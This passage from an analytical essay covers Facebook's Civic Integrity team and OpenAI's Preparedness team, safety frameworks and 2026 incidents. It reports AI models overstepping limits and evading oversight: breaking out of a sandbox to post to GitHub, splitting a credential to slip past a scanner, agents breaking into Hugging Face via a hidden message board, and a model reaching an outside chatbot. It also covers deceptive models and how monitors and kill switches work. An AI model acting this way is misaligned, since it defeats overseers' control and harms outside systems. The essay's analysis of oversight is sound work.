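None of these changes required software to decide whether a post was true or hateful. Staff thought this made the changes easier to defend, and more useful in countries where Facebook had few fact-checkers. They planned to compare the groups on misinformation and inflammatory posts, but also on interactions and visits to the site, so a change could reduce misinformation and still fail the test.

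Changes with good results could still be blocked, because major launches also went through a review that included Public Policy, the department that deals with governments. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo that a departing employee posted in December 2020, describes the reviewers as mainly interested in the effect on politicians and large news outlets. In July 2020 the reviewers vetoed changes to group recommendations, partly because political figures who lost traffic might accuse Facebook of bias before the election.

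The committee's staff found that Public Policy had final approval over Civic Integrity's work, so it could block the launch of a remedy the team had tested. In June 2020, an engineering lead for civic integrity argued that Facebook should separate the people who wrote its content rules from those who managed its relations with governments. Defenders of the arrangement said Public Policy supplied knowledge of local politics and regulation. One colleague who replied to the departing employee's memo thought Facebook was already restricting too much speech.

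### The boost for predicted sharing

For each post it might show, Facebook's software estimated two quantities. The "upstream" term was how likely the viewer was to react. The "downstream" term was how much other people would share or comment if the viewer passed the post on. In simplified form, the post's value was:

value = (a × upstream) + (b × downstream)

Suppose the weights a and b both equal 1. A friend's holiday photograph that scores 4 upstream and 1 downstream totals 5. A rumour about ballot fraud that scores 2 upstream and 6 downstream totals 8, so it appears higher in the feed. If Facebook sets b to zero, the photograph ranks higher, with 4 to the rumour's 2.

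Data scientists tested removing the boost from posts about civic and health matters and found that this reduced the spread of false content. Facebook removed it for those subjects in spring 2020. This was a changed decision, but a limited one, because the boost still applied to most other posts.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on divisive and false content, then asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to extend the change. In her notes from April 2020, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

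The refusal mattered partly because Facebook's software was bad at recognising civic posts, and any political rumour it failed to classify as civic kept its boost. In some tests the software missed up to 35% of civic posts, and coverage was also poor in many of the countries at greatest risk.

The departing employee also made a technical case against the proposal in a separate post. Removing the boost penalises everything people are likely to pass on, including harmless jokes. He argued that Facebook could remove more misinformation for the same loss of activity by penalising only the posts that software rated as probably false. He also pointed out that engineers still got credit for downstream activity when Facebook judged their experiments, so they had an incentive to bring the same posts back in another way. He admitted that he had not followed the debate closely. His alternative required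 software that could reliably recognise false posts, and the staff who favoured removing the boost doubted that Facebook had it.

Concern about losing user activity can't explain every refusal. Time reported on another proposal made to Zuckerberg, which would have limited pages that reposted other people's viral material. These pages accounted for nearly two-thirds of the misinformation from Facebook pages but less than a fifth of page views. Staff expected no fall in daily visits or in likes on other posts, but Zuckerberg appeared to discourage further research.

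### Emergency measures for the 2020 election

Civic Integrity also prepared 63 temporary "break the glass" measures for the election. Zuckerberg and other executives were sceptical at first, and they delayed or weakened some measures, but they approved a substantial set before polling day. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the estimated chance that it broke the rules. A post that software rated as 40% likely to incite violence would lose 40% of its distribution. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, writes that executives had hesitated to act on such uncertain ratings. Jackson helped write the committee staff's memo, which gives dates for a dozen measures, including these:

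| Measure | Start (2020) | End (2020) | After 6 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote posts likely to incite violence | 26 October | 3 December | Back until 25 January |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | Back for two other false claims until 30 January |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted falsehoods | 5 November | 3 December | Back from 14 to 29 January |
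| Favour news publishers with higher quality ratings | 7 November | 10 December | Back from 13 January to 16 February |
| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Kept | Kept |

The emergency measures are one of the clearest examples of a changed decision at any of these companies, because Facebook's settings before October and after early December show how it would have run the site without them.

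Reports of violence and incitement on Facebook rose by as much as 45% in the days after the vote but were back to normal by the start of December. The company set 8 December as its target for ending the measures. It then ended at least 34 of them, by the committee staff's count. An earlier analysis of a company spreadsheet, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), put the number at up to 22. Facebook staff switched off three measures too early by mistake, and the company decided not to restore them because the error was unlikely to be obvious.

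Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections until Georgia's Senate elections on 5 January. Executives considered the measures suitable only for national events that might overwhelm the normal safeguards. Meta wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) that it had expected a disputed result and planned through to the inauguration on 20 January. It extended several measures against incitement but ended others early, which does not fit that plan well.

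Supporters of Donald Trump who believed the election had been stolen organised in Facebook groups called "Stop the Steal". The original group gained about 361,000 members in under 23 hours before Facebook removed it on 5 November. Staff reviewed 321 similar groups that month and acted against 43. Facebook had no rule against false claims that an election was illegitimate, so moderators could act against a group only if it broke another rule.

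Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study the problem. He later wrote that his superior, Guy Rosen, had refused because even studying it would "create momentum and expectation for action". Fortune (2021) reported that managers held emergency meetings and approved further restrictions when rioters entered the Capitol on 6 January. Over the following days Facebook restored many of the measures it had ended in December.

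Haugen blames the December decision on a preference for growth over safety. The committee's staff thought Facebook's failures were due more to fear of angering Republican politicians. Evidence supports both explanations. The July veto was openly political, and in February 2021 Facebook's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the measures affecting groups.

One of those measures limited how many people a user could invite to a group each day. Facebook calculated that the limit had cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and the number of active groups by 1% to 2%. Facebook had only anecdotal evidence of the benefits, although the limit had stopped several hundred people from sending more invitations to the first Stop the Steal group. An executive weighing the limit would have had precise figures for its drawbacks but no measure of its benefits.

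The attack might have happened even if Facebook had kept every measure. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee that the falsehoods also came from television, other websites and the president. He thought a ban on questioning the result would have silenced a large part of the political right.

### How far the measures worked

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) examined views of news links on Facebook over about a year. The share of those views that went to untrustworthy outlets was around 24% lower, in relative terms, after the election than before it.

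They published this partly to challenge an experiment that outside academics had run with Meta. Users given a feed in order of posting time saw more untrustworthy content than users with the normal feed, so Facebook's ordinary ranking seemed to protect people. But the experiment ran from September to December 2020, and some of the protection could have come from the temporary measures. The academics stood by their results.

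The 24% estimate has no comparison group. Untrustworthy outlets' share also stayed low from 3 November to 8 March, even though for nearly eight of those weeks Facebook was not favouring better-rated publishers. Other measures may have done more to keep the share low, or the news itself may have changed. An earlier study of the same adjustment, by Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos, found little effect.

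*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) used much fuller data, covering about a billion posts that American adults shared. The number of false posts with at least 100 shares fell by about 90% between 1 July and 1 December 2020, then rose again around the time Facebook ended the measures. The number of all widely shared posts fell by only about 30%, so a general loss of interest can't explain the difference. But the fall in false posts began in July, months before most of the measures, so some of it must have another cause. Some of the co-authors were Meta employees, and the academic co-authors asked the company for more detail about its interventions but didn't get it.

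Individual users started 89% of the widely shared false posts, but Facebook's normal penalties for repeatedly posting falsehoods applied only to pages and groups. Facebook ended its emergency measure against individual repeat offenders after four weeks.

### The break-up

Rosen announced on 2 December 2020 that Facebook would divide Civic Integrity's work among separate teams. The Information reported that the staff would join Central Integrity, a larger organisation under Rosen. Facebook said this would spread the group's experience through the company, and OpenAI has since given a similar reason for dispersing safety staff. Specialists who work alongside product engineers can influence a design earlier than a separate team can, as Scott Charney argued when Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group.

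Critics believed Facebook made the change to reduce arguments, and former employees told Nieman Lab that management had grown tired of the team's criticism. The company had been planning the change since the summer, so it wasn't a reaction to events after the vote, and Chakrabarti had commented on the proposals. But Rosen had also assured the head of the news feed, in an email about the plans, that he was thinking about the news feed team's "rocky relationship" with Civic Integrity. He told Chakrabarti in a performance review that meeting expectations would require "zero drama" when working with other teams, which Chakrabarti took as a warning against dissent.

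Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had greatly expanded its safety work over four years and would continue to invest, but its attention to elections declined. More than 300 people from across the company had worked on its core election team in 2020, and about 60 were focused mainly on elections before the 2022 midterms, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding* quotes Chakrabarti, who had left by then, as calling it a big step backwards that the plans for 2022 mentioned no temporary ranking changes. Losing a single team with its own leader may have mattered most, since that team's job had been to prepare unpopular measures.

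### Automated risk review at Meta

In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments across its products. Human reviewers previously had to approve new features before launch. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements.

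Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, keep people on new or complex problems, and audit the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Automating checks on the thousands of minor changes a large company makes could give reviewers more time for the important ones. However, the checks rely on the product team's description of its own feature. If the team doesn't realise that a new sharing button could help a rumour spread, it may answer in a way that means no human ever reviews the feature.

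In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive responsible for privacy and compliance, told staff that automation meant the company no longer needed as many people in some areas. Earlier that year Meta had ended its American fact-checking programme and stopped limiting the spread of posts its systems identified as false, a change Platformer described in *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. The teams that succeeded Civic Integrity therefore have fewer reviewers and fewer tools.

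### Ethics staff at other companies

Three groups of researchers have interviewed people with comparable jobs elsewhere. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied staff responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. These employees had to coordinate work across departments they had no authority over. The researchers argued that they also had to work within three of their industry's assumptions: talented engineers can solve ethical problems themselves, the solution is usually a technical tool, and it must not cost too much. These assumptions favor measures such as checklists over proposals to cancel a profitable feature.

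Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described companies that acted mainly after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Some did the work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it under their employers' performance measures.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 technology workers. Their companies had often published principles that had little effect on products. Interviewees struggled to get attention when everyone was working towards a launch. Ethical harms were hard to express in numbers, while managers had numerical targets to meet. Interviewees had little formal power and relied on colleagues who knew and trusted them, so they lost influence when frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships.

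People who volunteer for such interviews may be unusually dissatisfied, and none of these studies measured whether ethics staff made products safer. But Facebook's documents, which were written for other purposes, describe similar problems, including the invitation limit, which had a measured downside but no measured benefit, and the reorganisation that dispersed the team.

Ali and colleagues also found that raising problems was personally risky for the workers, especially those from marginalised groups. If no procedure required anyone to respond, an objection could look like one employee obstructing a launch. Managers could then treat persistence as a fault in the employee, as Chakrabarti believed Rosen had done with him.

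## OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI tried to settle in advance the kind of arguments that Facebook's safety staff often had to make one measure at a time. In October 2023 it created the Preparedness team to study whether its most advanced models could cause a catastrophe, and two months later it published the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded for the first time that a model might have reached the framework's highest level of dangerous ability, and it held back parts of the model's training and release. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had already broken up the team, which OpenAI denies.

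### The team and its leaders

Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) lists the team's original subjects as persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and the ability of models to copy or adapt themselves without human help. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, was the team's first head. Under the first version of the framework, staff scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in each subject. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards on, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower.

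The team soon lost its first two heads. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 and became an intern on an OpenAI healthcare project. OpenAI then told Obsolete, more than a year before the reported break-up, that it had brought all safety governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

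In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the duties as running capability tests, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. Dylan Scandinaro left OpenAI's rival Anthropic to take the job in February 2026.

OpenAI also closed three teams that did related work. The Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, ended in May 2024 when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AI that matches people at most work, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment, a small group concerned with the company's stated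 purpose, ended in early 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. None of these teams decided whether a model was safe to release, so their closure is better evidence about OpenAI's research priorities than about its launches.

### What High and Critical mean

The version of the framework in force during the events of 2026 dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in its decisions. It kept two capability thresholds for each of three subjects:

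| Subject | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
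| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and have strong enough safeguards before releasing it. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large numbers of employees use it. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

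Staff start with automated tests, on which a passing score indicates that a model may have crossed a threshold. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can ask for slower tests, such as trials with outside experts. It also reviews a separate report on whether the safeguards are strong enough.

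The 2025 revision also loosened some commitments. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and that the company's other policies covered it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but complained that OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test models specially trained for dangerous subjects. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if even one competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, determine that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

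In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document for regulators in California and the European Union. In it, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, but the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the decision. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so leaders may decide without waiting for its recommendation. Leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, so they might replace a chair who objects too often.

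On paper, the Safety Advisory Group can advise and usually require a review, but only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), delay a release. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who would therefore have helped to review his own decisions. He was no longer on it that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

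### The reported break-up

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research staff under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety teams, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety, reporting to Glaese. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, chief research officer Mark Chen said the aim was to give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

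The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and Scandinaro had moved to studying AI that improves itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) links the breakup to OpenAI's preparations to go public and to Altman's instruction that staff cut back on "side quests".

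OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which reported it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. OpenAI's account and the one it was denying largely agree on who does the work, but differ on whether several specialists with the same boss still make up a team.

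The difference matters most for risks that span more than one field. If a model's hacking ability would let it switch off the monitoring that protects against biological misuse, the biologists and the security specialists may both see this as outside their job. Jain could take it up, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. Her superior is responsible for both research progress and safety, an arrangement similar to Microsoft's when it moved security staff into its cloud division.

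### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after publishing the framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests, and that OpenAI had chosen the launch date and invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests had taken one week. This person thought that was enough time, but said the schedule had been squeezed and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams.

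The Wall Street Journal reported that a fuller analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated the persuasion risk as medium, which was within the limit for release. Outsiders can't check which assessment was better. The tests do not appear to have affected the launch, and a bad result would have forced executives to cancel a product announcement at a few days' notice.

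In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this was not a very fair description and that the company's practices were still "really rigorous". The revised framework relied more heavily on automated tests, which can save time but can only measure dangers that somebody has already thought to test for. OpenAI's next problem was with behaviour its tests had missed.

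### Pausing a long-running model

In spring 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work on a problem for days without help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how this model kept trying to get past obstacles that had made earlier models give up.

In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated software environment meant to contain it, and then posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner recognised a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into fragments and reassembled them later, so that the scanner no longer detected it.

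OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

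OpenAI changed a decision here, since employees who had been using the model had to stop. The change was fairly easy to make because the model was not yet a product. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and it judged the severity of the remaining failures itself. In one that it rated low-severity, the model connected to other machines, and tried to connect to some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. A bank's security team would probably treat that as more serious.

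Before the much worse incident in July, OpenAI staff had seen in this episode that a persistent model could find its own way out of a sandbox. They responded by watching internal use of this model more closely, but OpenAI still did not monitor every experiment in which a model could use software tools.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of several other services. The agents had been coordinating for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. The main safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied to releasing a model or letting employees use it, but this harm came from testing an ability that staff are supposed to measure under the framework.

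OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were internal use of its best models and its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring did not cover all other runs that used tools. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called close tracking of what agents do "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

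Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI used the time to isolate its experiments better and extend its monitoring. Under the new procedure, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

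Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and pointed to its models' rapid progress. Altman also attributed the pause to faster progress, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Both causes probably mattered, but OpenAI's own chronology starts with the break-in, and it is hard to see why else the company would have cut off tool-using runs then.

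OpenAI did not publish the total cost, but experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Continued monitoring may cost more. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing used by the model activity it covers, so monitoring a run that uses $50 million of computing would cost roughly another $10 million.

### Rating Astra Critical

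On 6 August, while much of this work was still on hold, OpenAI concluded that a new model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, cites recent test results and expert assessments as the reason the company "cannot rule out" the rating. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay the release.

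OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the rating and gave the evidence for it. Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

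Outside evidence later supported the rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the model some extra access at the start.

It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. The 2025 version required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Meanwhile, the parts of Astra's training that met the new security requirements continued. On a strict reading,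 all of it should have stopped until the new standard existed. OpenAI could reply that it had only a provisional rating in August, and that it specified stricter controls as soon as it had one. The rule leaves room for this disagreement because it does not define how detailed a specification must be or who has to approve it.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI faced two dangers: criminals might use the model, and the model might attack something on its own initiative. To guard against criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added software that blocks suspicious ones, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with forbidden attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who made ten such attempts, each with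 an independent 8.5% chance of success, would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The other safeguards therefore need to stop many of the attacks that Astra fails to refuse.

To test for the second danger, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, attacked them in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing for a failure it had already studied closely, and Astra could still misbehave in other ways. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model while customers are using it.

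OpenAI declared these safeguards sufficient 25 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, and released the model that autumn as GPT-6 Astra. The delay and the restrictions on access were changes of plan, and the framework clearly influenced them, because it had defined the threshold before Astra existed.

### The September pause

On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring introduced after the July break-in raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. The August procedure had given them 30 minutes, but somebody shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

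OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. After the July break-in, it had left open a few network connections that its experiments needed, for example to record results and verify identities. It now had its own AI agents attack these connections, and in almost all of them the agents found flaws that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When training resumed, OpenAI cut its most advanced runs off from the internet altogether.

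It also built Control Room, a central system that can stop a job within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing more output. If someone has cancelled the job, the model can't continue, whatever the job's own code does. If Control Room fails, every job stops.

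OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its best models to the September pause, and the evidence for the pause was unusually direct. The incident also showed that people with the authority to stop a run may hesitate to use it, as the people on duty did even though they were expected to end the run. Control Room makes stopping faster once somebody gives the order. A monitor can also trigger a stop automatically, which helps if the people on duty are confused again, provided that its alarms are accurate enough for researchers to leave it switched on.

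### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the release. Jain said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

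OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later cited the model as an example of holding back a release to meet safety standards. Of all OpenAI's decisions, this one comes closest to the ideal evidence of a risk function's influence, because a named safety executive gave a safety finding as the reason for holding back a planned release. It is still unclear whether Jain made the decision or announced Altman's.

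OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product, but it lost only perhaps a month or two, and customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as the original GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Refusing to release the product would have been harder if a competitor had just released something much better.

### Why the largest interventions came after July

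Before July 2026, the clearest intervention was the temporary withdrawal of an internal research model. Within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had stopped major training twice, delayed one model and shelved another. It had reorganised its safety staff before taking any of these steps.

Supporters of the reorganisation can argue that it worked, because Chen had promised safety staff an earlier and more direct role, and two months later the head of safety was explaining why a major model would not go on sale. The Next Web's less favourable interpretation is that OpenAI dismantled the group responsible for such decisions just before it had to make one, and no longer had a named team that outsiders could hold responsible. The newspaper report of a break-up and the August pause came so close together that their order alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

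The break-in is a simpler explanation for most of the change. It showed that OpenAI could not contain models it was already testing, and it prompted letters from members of Congress and attention from a British regulator. Astra's abilities then reached a level at which the framework called for stronger action, regardless of how OpenAI had organised its staff. The September pause followed another escape. An executive who had resisted a pause in June would have had far more reason to accept one in August.

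The Preparedness team's most useful contribution may have been the definition of a Critical model, which its staff helped write long before Astra. The definition could remain influential for a while without the team, but somebody still has to run the tests honestly and keep the definitions up to date.

OpenAI's four posts about these events between 20 July and 1 September mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee, though both may have been closely involved. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so it probably has records showing whether the group asked for a pause before executives agreed to one, or wanted a longer one than it got. Without those records, the public knows that OpenAI stopped work but not how much the internal risk function influenced that decision.

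### Resignations and dismissals

Several people who did this work have accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but Fortune's reporting supported his specific complaint about computing power. He repeated his general criticism to the Financial Times after the reported break-up of the Preparedness team.

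Robinson's resignation in autumn 2026 is harder for OpenAI to dismiss as a dispute over research budgets, because he had led the drafting of the framework. He called the company's culture broken. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The pauses in August and September support the claim about slowing down, but both came after a model had escaped, and Robinson wanted the company to stop learning about such dangers by trial and error.

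On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

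OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Companies need to protect their secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. Nobody outside can judge this case without seeing the messages. But the dismissals can affect colleagues even if OpenAI was right. An engineer who is unsure which conversations with an outside evaluator are permitted may decide to have none, and at Peach Bottom, people who went outside the company finally got the reactors shut down.

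California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the case goes ahead, it could reveal internal records like those investigators obtained after Challenger and the 737 MAX crashes.

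### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

OpenAI has since tried to make developers show that an experiment is safe before it continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, proposed requiring structured safety documentation for every advanced reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the behaviour of each new generation of models is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor. Raj reported that by November researchers had to link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. OpenAI still regards rigorous safety cases as a goal, so an approved case may contain a much weaker argument than an aviation regulator would accept.

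OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model, since nobody yet knows how well it behaves. Once employees or customers can give the model access to other systems, its behaviour matters more, and reviewers need better evidence about it.

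Reviewers also have to consider how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that writes down its plan to cheat is much easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. If a new model behaved slightly better than its predecessor in tests but revealed much less of its reasoning, reviewers might sensibly keep it in the research stage for longer.

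These reviews start well before anyone proposes to release a model, which addresses a weakness that the July break-in exposed. The Safety Advisory Group's position has changed little. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. The company has also agreed to let in four outside assessors, but researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this involves less access than Altman had promised. If Jain's staff and the executives in charge of research disagree about whether a model is ready for the next stage, the 2025 framework still leaves the final decision to the chief executive unless the board steps in.

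## Safety reviewers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

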